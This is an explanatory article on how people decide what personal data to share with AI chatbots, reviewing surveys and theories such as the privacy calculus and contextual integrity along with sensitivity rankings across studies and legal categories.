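# How people decide what to share with AI apps: data sensitivity, usefulness to the task, and blanket refusal

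## What AI apps ask for and how the choice to share is studied

AI apps are programs that respond to users' questions and requests using a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text. The best known are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others do one job, such as planning meals or translating letters. Most work better when they have some facts about the user, so users must repeatedly decide what to share. Many people talk freely about their tastes, give more revealing facts when a task needs them, and withhold anything that would identify them or let a stranger reach them, while others apply the same rule to all information.

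Deciding what to share is harder in a chat than on a web form. A form's fields show what the company wants, while a chatbot accepts whatever the user types, and the back-and-forth invites more. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that conversations may therefore disclose far more about a person than forms or search queries do.

### How data reach an app

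AI apps usually ask for account details first. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects account holders' names, contact information, login credentials, dates of birth, and payment and transaction details. Users have little choice about these details, since refusing often means doing without the account. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Participants put contact details among the things they would least like to disclose in a chat, yet few had signed up with an anonymous email address or a pseudonym.

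AI apps also collect the conversation itself, including prompts and any files, images, audio or video the user uploads. People can decide whether to share each file or sentence. Developers may keep what users type after the conversation ends. King and colleagues read the May 2025 privacy policies of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that all six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. OpenAI's 2026 policy still allows this unless the user opts out.

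Finally, an app can draw on other accounts and on sensors. ChatGPT users can upload their phone's address book or share their GPS position. In 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT can also receive records from a nutrition app if the user has set that app to share with Apple Health or its Android counterpart (OpenAI, *Health in ChatGPT*). Approving a connection once can allow many later disclosures.

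AI apps collect some data automatically. OpenAI, for example, logs each visitor's internet address and infers a rough location from it. Users don't choose to share this data, so research on the choice to share provides little information about it.

### General, functional and identifying data

A user of a diet-planning app might mention that she likes vegetarian food and enter her weight and a nut allergy. The app also asks for her full name and phone number at sign-up.

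Her taste for vegetarian food is *general data*, a broad fact that is true of many people. Her weight and her allergy are *functional data*, which the app needs to do what she asked. A plan that ignores the allergy could make her ill. Her name and phone number are *identifying data*, which can be used to identify or contact one person. The phone number also belongs to the narrower group of *contact details*, along with email and postal addresses.

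These terms describe the part an item plays in a task, so the same fact can be classed differently in different apps. A diet app needs the user's weight to make a plan, but a translation app has no use for it, and a user who would happily give it to the diet app might wonder why the translation app was asking. An item can also play two parts at once: if the diet app starts delivering groceries, the user's home address becomes functional and stays identifying. Even general facts can identify someone when there are enough of them. Leom, Deegan and colleagues (2020), in *Information Disclosure in Mobile Device*, treat any piece of information as a potential identifier, or at least part of one. They criticise phone operating systems because their makers decide in advance which data count as "sensitive" and prompt the user only for those, though what feels sensitive varies with the person and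 the circumstances.

*Sensitivity* is how much harm or discomfort a person expects if a kind of data gets out or someone misuses it. *Task relevance* is whether the person thinks an item will improve the result they asked for. Malki and colleagues found that people tie the two closely together when they piloted their questionnaire. They asked how willing people would be to disclose various kinds of data to a chatbot, without specifying a task, and many participants struggled to answer because they could not picture a situation that would call for the disclosure. The researchers then told participants to assume that every item was relevant.

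A person who considers the diet app's questions one at a time, giving the allergy but refusing the phone number, weighs the expected benefit of sharing each item against the expected risk. This can be called a *granular stance*. Someone with a *blanket stance* applies one rule to all personal data, whatever the benefit. The rule is usually refusal, but accepting every request without looking is also a blanket stance.

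### The privacy calculus

The standard account of the granular stance is the *privacy calculus*, the theory that people disclose when the benefits they expect outweigh the risks they expect. In its simplest form, a person shares an item when

*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit of sharing it, *p* the probability that sharing leads to harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Suppose, in invented units, that the diet app's user puts the benefit of giving her weight at 10, the probability of harm at 2% and the harm at 100. The expected harm is 2, so she shares. Her phone number would get her a reminder by text message, worth 1 to her, but she fears spam and strangers' calls and puts the harm at 300. Expected harm is now 6, and she leaves the field blank. In the translation app her weight carries the same expected harm of 2 and a benefit of zero, so there she keeps it to herself.

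A blanket refuser ignores the benefit, *B*, and considers only the expected harm, *p* × *H*. No disclosure is perfectly safe, so the expected harm is always above zero and the person always refuses, however good the meal plan. Someone who weighs the benefit but thinks the harm would be enormous can look the same. To tell them apart, a researcher has to raise the benefit and see whether anyone's answer changes.

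Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US users of ChatGPT whether they would give chatbots access to their data in return for a benefit, on a scale where 0 meant strong disagreement, 50 neutral and 100 strong agreement. Willingness to share email averaged 16.6 when the benefit was more personal answers and 24.7 when it was a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Willingness to give access to the user's device rose from 21.4 to 26.7, and willingness to share search history barely changed. This is near-blanket refusal for these sources, though the same people leaned towards letting chatbots use their chat history (62.9 and 61.1). The averages cannot show whether everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot, and only people who did not shift at all would fit the blanket stance.

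Scholars were using the calculus to explain offline disclosure in the 1970s, before online shopping existed. Culnan and Armstrong (1999), in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, studied whether consumers would let companies build profiles of them from their transactions. Among people explicitly told about the company's fair information practices, privacy concerns no longer distinguished those who were willing from those who were not. In terms of the inequality, a promise of fair handling can lower *p* enough that worried and unworried people decide alike. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, combined the competing forces in one statistical model, fitted to answers from 369 respondents. Privacy concerns discouraged people from giving the data an online purchase requires, but trust in the internet and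 personal interest in what it offered could together outweigh the perceived risk.

*Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus*, a later study of purchases from an unfamiliar online seller, found that offering money for data could reduce disclosure when the data had little relevance to the purchase. Simply adding the reward to the other benefits would not predict this. A plausible explanation is that being paid for irrelevant data makes people wonder what it is really for, so the reward raises *p* as well as *B*.

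A more basic objection is that the inequality needs an estimate of *p*, and chatbot users often have a poor basis for one. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 36% of participants wrongly believed that opting out of model training would also remove what a model had already learned from their data. Malki and colleagues also warn against reading every disclosure as a considered trade. Some people distrust companies, see no way to protect themselves and give up trying, and their inaction can look like indifference. The formula also treats each item separately, although harms combine. A person's weight alone tells a stranger almost nothing, but a full name and phone number beside it reveal whose weight it is.

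### Contextual integrity

The calculus treats disclosure as an individual trade-off. *Contextual integrity*, the theory of the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, instead holds that a flow of personal data is acceptable when it fits the social norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the idea to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where older theories offered little basis for protecting privacy. She distinguished norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, which govern where that information may go afterwards. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medical patients, who properly share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

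*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists the five parameters of the mature version: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which data move, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law". In the diet app, the user is both sender and subject, the company is the recipient, her weight is the information type, and the transmission principle is the understanding that the company will use her weight to plan her meals. Changing any one of these may make the flow unacceptable. If the company passes her weight to an insurer, the recipient has changed. If she types in her husband's allergy, the subject has changed, and he may never have agreed.

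Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether data flow appropriately, not on whether they flow at all. A user can therefore tell the diet app about a nut allergy without losing any privacy, whereas the privacy calculus always counts this as a risk accepted for a gain. She also rejects any account that depends entirely on whether data are "sensitive". The survey of 2,889 US mobile users by Leom and colleagues supports her. On a scale from −3 to +3, average willingness to disclose health information was +1.19 when the recipient was family and −0.99 when it was a commercial organisation, even though respondents, on average, rated the data as slightly relevant to commercial organisations.

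The theory is awkward to apply to chatbots because it begins by favouring settled norms, and chatbots have few. Nissenbaum concedes that many new practices have no obvious precursor to compare them with. She suggests describing the information flow by its five parameters and then judging it by the interests and values at stake. She has also grown more open to a sixth parameter, *use*, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta proposed. The case for adding it is strong for chatbots, because the same recipient can use one message in two ways, as when a company answers a question about weight and later trains a model on it.

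### What each method can show

Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people and let researchers compare kinds of data, but they record what people expect they would do. Their results also depend heavily on wording. Malki and colleagues told everyone to assume the data was relevant, so their results show how willingness varies with the kind of data but not with relevance. They also grouped 42 items into 12 categories to avoid tiring participants, so full names and email addresses share one score. Interviews reveal reasons and misunderstandings that rating scales miss, such as the belief that ChatGPT works like a search engine, but they usually involve few people.

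Chat logs record what users typed, which often differs from what people say in surveys. Tran and colleagues report that ShareGPT, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations, was taken offline after social security numbers were found in it. However, logs don't show what users thought of typing and left out. If a conversation contains no phone number, the user may have refused to share one, or the task may not have required it.

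Experiments can separate the effects of different factors on people's judgments. Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. They randomly and independently varied seven features of each scenario, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented, so they could estimate the effect of each. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected participants' ratings, but the recipient had no detectable effect. Leom and colleagues asked about disclosing data to a recipient directly, whereas these scenarios concerned a company passing on existing chats, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. The effects Tran and colleagues found were small. For example, collecting data without telling the user lowered ratings of appropriateness by about 4 points out of 100.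 Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the factors that affected these judgments may or may not affect what people type.

Many studies also measure general privacy concern, often with the scale from *Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC)*, which Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal published in 2004. People rate their agreement with statements about how much data companies collect, how much control users have over their data, and whether companies are open about what they do with it. The score describes an attitude towards online companies in general. Malki and colleagues decided against using such scales because they are not tailored to particular technologies, and wrote scenarios about chatbots instead. A high score also doesn't show whether a very worried person would refuse to give the diet app any data, or would give it her weight and allergy but not her phone number.

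## How users rank kinds of data by sensitivity

Several research teams have asked chatbot users about a dozen or more kinds of data separately, rather than measuring privacy concern in general. One team asked what people would be willing to share, another what they hesitate to share, and two more what they had already shared. The results were very similar for the kinds of data people guard most and least, but differed for many of the kinds in between.

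### From hobbies to bank details

Malki and colleagues showed 211 UK participants a mock-up of a fictional chatbot called ConvoGenie and asked them to imagine using it regularly. Participants then rated how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of data when the data was relevant to the conversation. The scale ran from 1 to 5, with the points labelled "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "quite" and "very willing". The table gives the share who answered "not at all willing" and the share who answered "moderately willing" or higher.

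| Kind of data | Not at all willing | At least moderately willing |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and interests | 5.7% | 85.8% |
| General demographics (age, race, gender) | 9.5% | 73.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | 68.7% |
| Religion or political affiliation | 16.6% | 63.0% |
| Health and medical history | 20.9% | 47.4% |
| Budget and purchases | 28.4% | 43.2% |
| Personal life and relationships | 32.7% | 35.5% |
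| Work content | 47.9% | 32.7% |
| Credit score | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| Identifiable contact details | 65.9% | 11.8% |
| Personal photos | 69.7% | 12.8% |
| Banking details | 93.4% | 1.9% |

Almost everyone would discuss a favourite book with a chatbot. Only 14 of the 211 people were willing to share banking details, such as a card number, and none of them was more than moderately willing.

Three of the 12 kinds of data concern money. About 28% of people refused outright to share their budget and purchases, 51% their credit score and 93% their banking details, so the topic explains little about whether people will share the data. A monthly budget reveals how someone lives, but a stranger with their card number can spend their money.

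The ranking in the table is only approximate. With 211 participants, a figure near 50% could easily be off by seven points in either direction, so the survey is too small to show whether people guard a credit score more closely than work documents. Contact details and photos swap places depending on which column is used to rank them. Health data is the most striking case. Just over half of participants were reluctant or unwilling to share it, but only a fifth refused outright and the other 32% were "slightly" willing, so counting refusals alone makes health data look easy to share.

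Broad categories also hide differences within them. The health question covered "health, fitness, or medical history", so a participant who would gladly mention bad sleep but never an HIV diagnosis had to give both the same rating. Names and phone numbers also shared one score. People probably mind giving their name less, so the 65.9% probably understates their reluctance to share their phone number.

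### Items people hesitate over

A US survey split these categories up. In *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen gave 267 chatbot users a list of personal details and asked them to tick every one they were "most hesitant to share" with a chatbot. The most frequently ticked were:

- credit card number: 94.8%
- social security number: 91.4%
- phone number: 82.8%
- computer information, such as a device ID, an internet address or a password: 80.9%
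- postal address: 80.5%
- medical information: 70.0%

The figures then drop steeply, to 28.8% for income, 28.5% for political affiliation, 18.7% each for sexual orientation and religion, 14.6% for age, 12.4% for race, 11.2% for gender and 10.9% for education.

A second list asked which favourites people would hesitate to name, and 59.4% ticked nothing. Few hesitated over a favourite snack (5.3%), sport (6.8%) or TV show (7.1%), but more did over a favourite family member (35.3%), friend (30.5%) or teacher (27.8%). Those last three answers name another person, so contextual integrity would predict some reluctance, as it would about sharing a husband's allergy.

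On the questionnaire, people ticked what they did not want to share, but Gumusel and colleagues sometimes describe these percentages as if they measured willingness, so anyone quoting the paper should check the questionnaire. For example, they cite the 35.3% as evidence that respondents were generally willing to share a favourite family member, and they call snacks and sports "less commonly shared", although a favourite snack worried respondents least of all. Some of the statistical results may have the same problem. The paper reports that LGBTQ+ participants were more likely to disclose their social security numbers. If the model predicted ticks, as the questionnaire suggests, the result would mean that they were more hesitant.

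The survey asked which items people were *most* hesitant to share, so someone who left income unticked may still dislike sharing it, only less than a card number. The percentages also may not hold for American users in general, because the researchers used a convenience sample, recruited through LinkedIn, X, Reddit and their own acquaintances. About 61% of participants were under 35, compared with 23% of the US population.

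The survey shows that a general question can hide differences in how people feel about particular kinds of data. When Gumusel and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were sharing "personal information" with chatbots, the average answer was 2.18 out of 5, and about 61% said they were uncomfortable. Yet most of the same people had no hesitation about sharing any of the favourites. People asked about personal information in general may well picture a card number or a home address.

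### Never shared, or never needed

Stated willingness and hesitation both concern what people think they would do. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, in *AI is from the devil* (2025), asked what people had done. They recruited 422 people from around the world and sorted them into four groups:

- 138 who used only online chatbots such as ChatGPT (the service-only users)
- 122 who also ran a chatbot on their own computer
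- 41 who ran one only on their own computer
- 121 who used no chatbot

The researchers asked the first two groups how often they shared each of 20 kinds of data with online chatbots, on a scale from "I never share" to "I usually share", and told them to count only occasions when the data would have been relevant.

Among service-only users, 92.0% had never shared account credentials such as passwords, and 77.5% had never shared personal identifiers, which cover names, ID numbers, email addresses and phone numbers. About three quarters had shared their gender, their habits, and their job or education. Age and physical health came next, with 32.6% never having shared their age and 39.1% never having shared their physical health.

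Some other items on the list seem out of line with the other surveys. Religion was among the data people had shared least. Among service-only users, 62.3% had never mentioned it, about the same as the 61.6% who had never shared details of their wealth. Zufferey and colleagues warn against concluding that people guard their religion. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may never have had a reason to mention it.

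Sharing rates don't always reflect how worried people are about a kind of data. When asked how they would feel if a chatbot company had access to each kind, 73.9% of the service-only users said they would be at least moderately worried about their wealth details, but only 18.9% about their religion, although they had shared the two at nearly the same rate. Criminal records are a more extreme example. They were the least shared of all 20 kinds, even less than passwords, with 94.9% of users not having shared them, yet about a third of these users were not at all worried about a company having them. Most people presumably have no criminal record to share.

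The relevance instruction should in principle have removed this problem, since a person who never had reason to mention religion has no occasions to count. But the scale had no "not applicable" answer, and "I never share" was the closest option.

People who ran their own chatbot as well as using online ones shared more of almost every kind of data with online services than people who used only those services. Only 19.7% of them had never shared anything about their mental health, compared with 54.3% of service-only users. They were no less worried about any kind of data, and half cited privacy as a reason for running a chatbot at home. But they used online chatbots more often and for more things, and 40% used them for emotional support, compared with 12% of service-only users. That difference in use seems the best explanation for the gap in mental health data. The three kinds of data that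 people most often had never shared were the same in both groups: criminal records, credentials and personal identifiers.

### A check with a representative sample

Malki and colleagues and Zufferey and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Grosse and Ebert also used Prolific for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), but they began with 3,270 UK adults chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% of them used a chatbot at least weekly. The researchers asked only these regular users about kinds of data, and received 906 usable answers. The survey is therefore a good guide to regular UK users in June and July 2024, when it was conducted, but a much weaker guide to the whole public.

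Participants reported how often they shared each of 12 kinds of information, separately for work and for leisure. Of the 601 who used chatbots at work, more than 92% had never shared bank account numbers, passwords or passport numbers there. For most other kinds the figure was above 75%, but half had shared location and time at least once. Results for leisure use were similar.

These results fit well with those of Zufferey and colleagues, where 92.0% of service-only users had never shared credentials and 49.3% had never shared location. The two samples were recruited differently and answered differently worded questions, but they ranked passwords and location almost the same. But even for the most guarded data, the remaining 8% at work amounts to as many as 48 people for each of bank details, passwords and passport numbers, and leaked passwords in particular can do great harm.

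Like all self-reports, the survey covers only the sharing that people notice. Grosse and Ebert give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about having depression and asks what to do. That person has disclosed a health condition but may remember only asking for advice, so the figures for health and relationships are probably too low. People notice when they type a passport number, so the figures for passports and cards are probably more accurate.

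### Where the rankings agree

Comparing the three longer lists shows which kinds of data keep a similar rank when the question changes. The figures from Zufferey and colleagues are for service-only users.

| Kind of data | Malki and colleagues: not at all willing | Gumusel and colleagues: hesitant | Zufferey and colleagues: never shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card details, passwords | 93.4% (banking) | 94.8% (credit card) | 92.0% (credentials) |
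| Contact details and other identifiers | 65.9% | 82.8% (phone) | 77.5% |
| Health | 20.9% | 70.0% | 39.1% physical, 54.3% mental |
| Income and spending | 28.4% (budget) | 28.8% (income) | 61.6% (wealth) |
| Religion | 16.6% (with politics) | 18.7% | 62.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | 18.7% | 52.9% |
| Gender | 9.5% (with age and race) | 11.2% | 23.9% |

The top two rows and the bottom row rank the same on all three questions. More than nine in ten people withhold data that would let a stranger spend their money or log in as them. Roughly two thirds to four fifths withhold data that would let a stranger identify or reach them. Very few people worry about sharing their gender. This agreement is strong evidence for the ranking of those rows, because an error in one question, such as counting people who never had a reason to share, would not reappear in the other two.

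Religion and sexual orientation rank low in sensitivity in the two attitude surveys but high when sensitivity is inferred from behaviour. This is the pattern one would expect if people had no reason to mention them, so the attitude surveys are the better guide to their sensitivity.

Health data is harder to rank. In the UK survey, people were slightly more willing to share it than a household budget. In the US survey, they were more than twice as likely to hesitate over medical information as over income. Part of the difference comes from the questions. The US survey's "medical information" sounds more serious than the UK survey's "health, fitness, or medical history", and the UK survey measured outright refusal, which is a stricter test than hesitation. UK participants were also told to assume that the data was relevant, whereas the US question mentioned no task. Americans may also be more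 protective of health data, perhaps because they worry more about insurers or employers, but neither survey tested for a national difference. The evidence so far supports placing health data in the middle of the ranking, though its position depends heavily on how the question is asked.

### The conversation itself

Users also tend to consider chatbot conversations sensitive as a whole. At the end of their survey of ChatGPT users, Tran and colleagues asked participants to label 14 kinds of personal information as "highly sensitive", "sensitive" or "not sensitive". The list included social security numbers, phone calls, emails and chatbot conversations. About 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts.

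Much of what people type is harmless, but a log contains all of it. In the same survey, 47.0% said they often discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal matters. One conversation about a rash reveals little, but a year of conversations might also reveal the person's salary, divorce and town, and anyone rating the log has to rate all of it together.

The order of the questions may have raised the figure. Participants had already judged the 30 scenarios about outsiders receiving their chats, which would make them more likely to think of chat logs as sensitive.

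The same people considered their email less sensitive than their chat history but were no more willing to give it to chatbots, so sensitivity was not all that mattered. Contextual integrity explains this easily. The chatbot company already has the conversations, so using them to improve the answers involves no new recipient, whereas giving the company access to an email account does.

### Why legal categories do not match

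Legal lists of sensitive data differ considerably from users' lists. The best known legal list is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Companies may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

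Of the 12 kinds of data Malki and colleagues studied, participants were least likely to refuse to share five: race (grouped with age and gender), sexual orientation, religion and politics, health, and personality and interests. The first four include data in the GDPR's special categories. Participants refused far more often to share bank details, credit scores and phone numbers, which are ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

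California's privacy law comes closer to users' views. Its list of "sensitive personal information" includes social security and passport numbers, account log-ins with their passwords, and card numbers with their security codes. It also includes religion, race, health and sexual orientation. The list therefore covers what people guard most and several things they share readily, but it still omits ordinary phone numbers and postal addresses.

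One reason for the mismatch is that the GDPR's categories cover data that others have used to persecute people or discriminate against them, whereas survey averages mostly reflect the views of the majority. Most people can tell a chatbot their religion or sexual orientation without fearing any consequences, but a few could lose their job, family or safety if it were exposed. Lawmakers trying to protect those few therefore have good reason to ignore the averages.

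In the survey by Malki and colleagues, sexual orientation drew the largest share of "very willing" answers of all 12 kinds of data, at 21.8%, just ahead of personality and interests. Yet 14.2% refused outright to share it, more than twice as many as refused to discuss their interests. The odds that a woman would be willing to share her sexual orientation at all were about a quarter of a man's, after allowing for age, education and chatbot use, and participants aged 35 to 54 were less willing than those aged 25 to 34. The researchers did not ask participants for their own sexual orientation, so it is unclear whether those with the most to lose were the ones who refused.

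Another reason is that information about health, and sometimes belief, can be useful to the task. Asking about a drug's side effects is of little use without naming the condition the drug treats, whereas card numbers rarely improve an answer. Users who weigh benefits will therefore share much of the data the law protects most, while still thinking it sensitive.

Gumusel and colleagues argue that legal definitions of personal data are too narrow, because regulators concentrate on a few identifiers while companies can combine apparently harmless preferences to reveal who someone is. The risk is real, but the criticism does not apply equally to all US laws. The California definition that the researchers themselves adopt covers any information that someone could reasonably link to a person or household. It already includes a favourite restaurant stored in a named account, although that information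 does not receive the extra protection given to sensitive data.

The two lists can differ without either being wrong, because users are deciding what to type and legislators are deciding what companies may do. But an app that asks for confirmation only before collecting legally sensitive data will interrupt people over things many of them would share anyway, and will request their phone numbers without that confirmation step.

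## Why phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers are withheld

A fact can be sensitive because it is intimate, like a diagnosis, or because it identifies one person, like a phone number. Many chatbot users will confess to being lonely, which could be true of millions of people, but withhold their phone number, which identifies them even though it reveals nothing about their lives.

### Intimate facts without a name

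Sexual health is a good test because many people find it hard to discuss. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,287 UK adults in 2022 about chatbots that assess a person's risk of sexually transmitted infections. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be telling such a chatbot 21 things, including their name, the ethnicity of their sexual partners and the symptoms of an infection. Higher scores on the five-point scale meant more discomfort.

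People were least comfortable sharing identifying information, which averaged 2.56, against 2.26 for sensitive health information and 1.66 for demographic facts. If the true averages were equal, differences this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such surveys (*F* = 66.51). The gap between identifying and health information is small, about a quarter of the usual spread in people's answers. All three averages fall on the comfortable side of neutral. People disagreed more about identifying information than about the other two kinds.

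The researchers derived these three groups from people's answers to the 21 items instead of choosing them in advance. They used a principal components analysis, which groups questions that the same people tend to answer alike. Unease about giving one identifying item therefore went with unease about the others more than with unease about symptoms. The technique they used keeps the groups uncorrelated by design, so it can show that they exist but not how independent they are.

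Different factors also seem to drive the two kinds of discomfort. Familiarity with chatbots, opinions of them and ease in talking to doctors about sex together accounted for 43% of the variation in discomfort about health information. The researchers' model accounted for only 16% of the variation for identifying information, so it left out most of what makes people guard details such as their names.

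Nadarzynski and colleagues then interviewed 41 of the participants and showed them a working sexual-health chatbot. The interviewees were generally willing to discuss sensitive matters anonymously, but many were uneasy about giving a name or phone number. One doubted they would give an email address because of "having like all these things linked to me". Anonymity did not make every subject easy to discuss, and another interviewee expected some people to hide their HIV status even from a chatbot. This research predates ChatGPT, and participants were thinking of a health service's chatbot, which they may have trusted more than a technology company's.

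People who use chatbots as companions confide more, and over a longer time. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. Participants told their companions about their mental health, families, finances and sex lives. Several found this easier than talking to people they knew, partly because a bot can't gossip with mutual friends.

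Many of the same people concealed their identities. Two withheld their full names, four withheld photos, and two withheld government identifiers such as social security numbers. Four used fake names, one used a separate email address, and two avoided usernames that contained their real name or birth date. Chiu and Foote identify 10 of the 15 as taking at least one of these steps. The true number may be higher, since interview studies usually cite participants as examples rather than counting every case.

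Chiu and Foote explain this by distinguishing between privacy from the companion and privacy from the company that runs it. One participant said the company worried them more than the technology did. A fake name suits someone who feels this way, because they can tell the companion everything without the company easily knowing who they are. The interviews show how people who confide in chatbots protect themselves, but not how common this is. The researchers recruited from a Replika forum and a research panel, and mostly looked for people who had already shared personal information.

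### What a name adds

The privacy calculus can explain this behaviour if it accounts for how harms combine. Suppose a user has told an app about her depression, and outsiders finding out would do her 500 invented units of harm. The chance that the app's chats leak is 2%. If she has not given her name, someone reading the leaked chats has a 1 in 20 chance of working out who she is, so her expected harm is 0.02 × 0.05 × 500 = 0.5. If she has given her full name, the expected harm is 0.02 × 500 = 10. Giving her name adds 9.5 to the expected harm, even though her name is not a secret.

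In general, giving a name adds an expected harm of

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

where *p* is the probability that outsiders see the chats, *r* the probability that they could identify the user without the name, and *H* the harm if they connect the contents to her. Had she discussed only her favourite films, *H* might be 5 and the name would add about 0.1. The same name in the same app therefore becomes more costly to give as the conversation becomes more personal. The formula also shows how users can go wrong. Someone who assumes that *r* is close to zero will expect too much from a fake name, because ordinary details can sometimes identify a person.

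A small Danish study partly supports this account. In *Patient perspectives on data sharing regarding implementing and using artificial intelligence*, Mikkelsen, Sørensen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 10 patients about sharing health records to develop AI tools for family doctors. Consistent with the formula, six said a promise of anonymity would make it easier to agree, and eight said sensitive entries in their records would make them warier.

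Three of the patients thought their medical records held nothing interesting and were happy to share them, but disliked the idea of sharing their email address, home address or social security number. *H* is tiny for a dull record, so linking the record to a person should hardly matter. These identifiers must therefore carry some harm of their own. A stranger can call a phone number, turn up at an address or use an ID number for fraud, but can do much less with a name alone.

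### Web users in 1998

People were guarding their phone numbers long before chatbots. In November 1998, Cranor, Reagle and Ackerman (1999) asked 381 American internet users, drawn from a panel run with the magazine *FamilyPC*, how comfortable they felt giving various kinds of information to websites. The table shows the share who said "always" or "usually" comfortable.

| Information | Always or usually comfortable |
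|---|---|
| Favourite television show | 82% |
| Favourite snack | 80% |
| Email address | 76% |
| Age | 69% |
| Information about their computer | 63% |
| Full name | 54% |
| Postal address | 44% |
| Health | 18% |
| Income | 17% |
| Phone number | 11% |
| Credit card number | 3% |
| Social security number | 1% |

People's comfort with sharing the three contact details varied widely. Seven times as many were comfortable giving an email address as a phone number, although a company can use either to reach them.

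The health figure counts against the idea that people guard their identity more closely than intimate facts. Three times as many respondents were comfortable giving their full name as their health information, the reverse of what Nadarzynski and colleagues found. The setting probably explains much of the difference. Websites in 1998 rarely needed health information, but online shops needed a name to deliver a parcel, and 77% of the respondents had bought something online. A sexual-health chatbot needs health information to assess someone's risk, but not their name.

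Some of the survey's other questions tested the effect of asking for a name more directly. In one, 84% said they would give a news, weather and sports site their zip code and answer questions about their interests in return for customised information, but only 49% would if the site also required their name. In another, 58% would tell a banking site about their income and investments in return for customised advice, but only 35% would also give their name and address to receive a booklet by post. The news question is the cleaner test, because some people may not have wanted the bank's booklet.

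The 35-point drop for the news site is larger than expected from the linking formula, since few people would be harmed if a stranger learned that they followed baseball. Respondents may have objected to the marketing they expected to receive.

The sample was not representative, as respondents were heavy internet users and better educated than most people then online. But when Cranor and colleagues grouped respondents by how much they worried about privacy, the groups largely agreed on which kinds of data were most and least sensitive.

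### The reasons people give

Fear of being traced is the best documented reason among chatbot users, because people have stated it in their own words in several studies. One of the companion users thought that sharing text was fine because nobody could trace it back to them, but that a company could trace a photo of a face. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 14 people mentioned data linking and re-identification when asked an open question about what made it hard to protect their privacy. That is about one in eleven of those who gave a usable answer, but they raised the topic without being prompted.

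Leaks and hacking also worry people. One of Chiu and Foote's participants mentioned the many data leaks in the news and expected people to be more careful with their own data than companies would be. When Malki and colleagues asked participants about various scenarios, 63% were "quite" or "very" concerned about a cyberattack that exposed users' chat histories together with their names and email addresses. For a browser extension that leaked a user's prompts, with no mention of a name, the figure was 45%. This is consistent with a name making a leak worse, but the scenarios differ in other ways too. For example, a participant who never installs browser extensions had little reason to worry about the second.

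Cranor and colleagues suggest that people guard credit card and social security numbers because they fear fraud. They write that they "suspect" publicity about identity theft had made people aware of the danger, and that medical records had received less publicity. This is a sensible guess, but respondents did not give this reason themselves.

The evidence on unwanted contact is mixed. Respondents in 1998 complained in their own words about junk mail and telemarketers. Among those willing to give a site their name and postal address in return for free pamphlets and coupons, 61% said they would be less likely to if the site shared the details with other companies for marketing. But Cranor and colleagues are again guessing about the difference between phone and email. They suspect that calls are more annoying than emails and harder to avoid, and cite a 1991 survey in which people were much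 more likely to call marketing an invasion of privacy when it came by phone than by post.

The idea that people withhold identifiers from chatbots to avoid unwanted contact is mostly an inference from this older research. The people quoted in the chatbot interviews worried about being traced and about leaks, but didn't mention nuisance calls. Spam filters and call blocking may have made unwanted contact less of a worry, or people who confide in companion apps may have more serious fears. A survey could test this by asking people why they withhold their phone numbers from chatbots, with unwanted calls as one of the possible answers.

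People probably also withhold identifiers because these details rarely improve the answer. A chatbot replies in the same window, so it doesn't need a phone number, and a placeholder can usually replace a name. But this can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of Malki and colleagues' participants refused outright to share contact details even when told to assume they were relevant. Some participants may have found that assumption hard to believe.

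People may be less resistant to sharing an identifier when it has a use. One person interviewed by Nadarzynski and colleagues said they would give a chatbot whatever information it asked for if it were booking them an appointment for PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection. Many interviewees wanted a chatbot that could book appointments. In the survey, 26% said they would order a home testing kit, which requires a postal address, if the chatbot rated their risk as average. People who would give their address to receive a kit may still object to having that address stored with their answers about condom use.

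### Which identifiers are off-limits

Phone numbers come closest to being off-limits, but most users give an email address because most chatbots require one to open an account. Few of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed had used an anonymous email address or a pseudonym. Of the eight protective steps in the survey, only opting out of model training was less common, at 7%.

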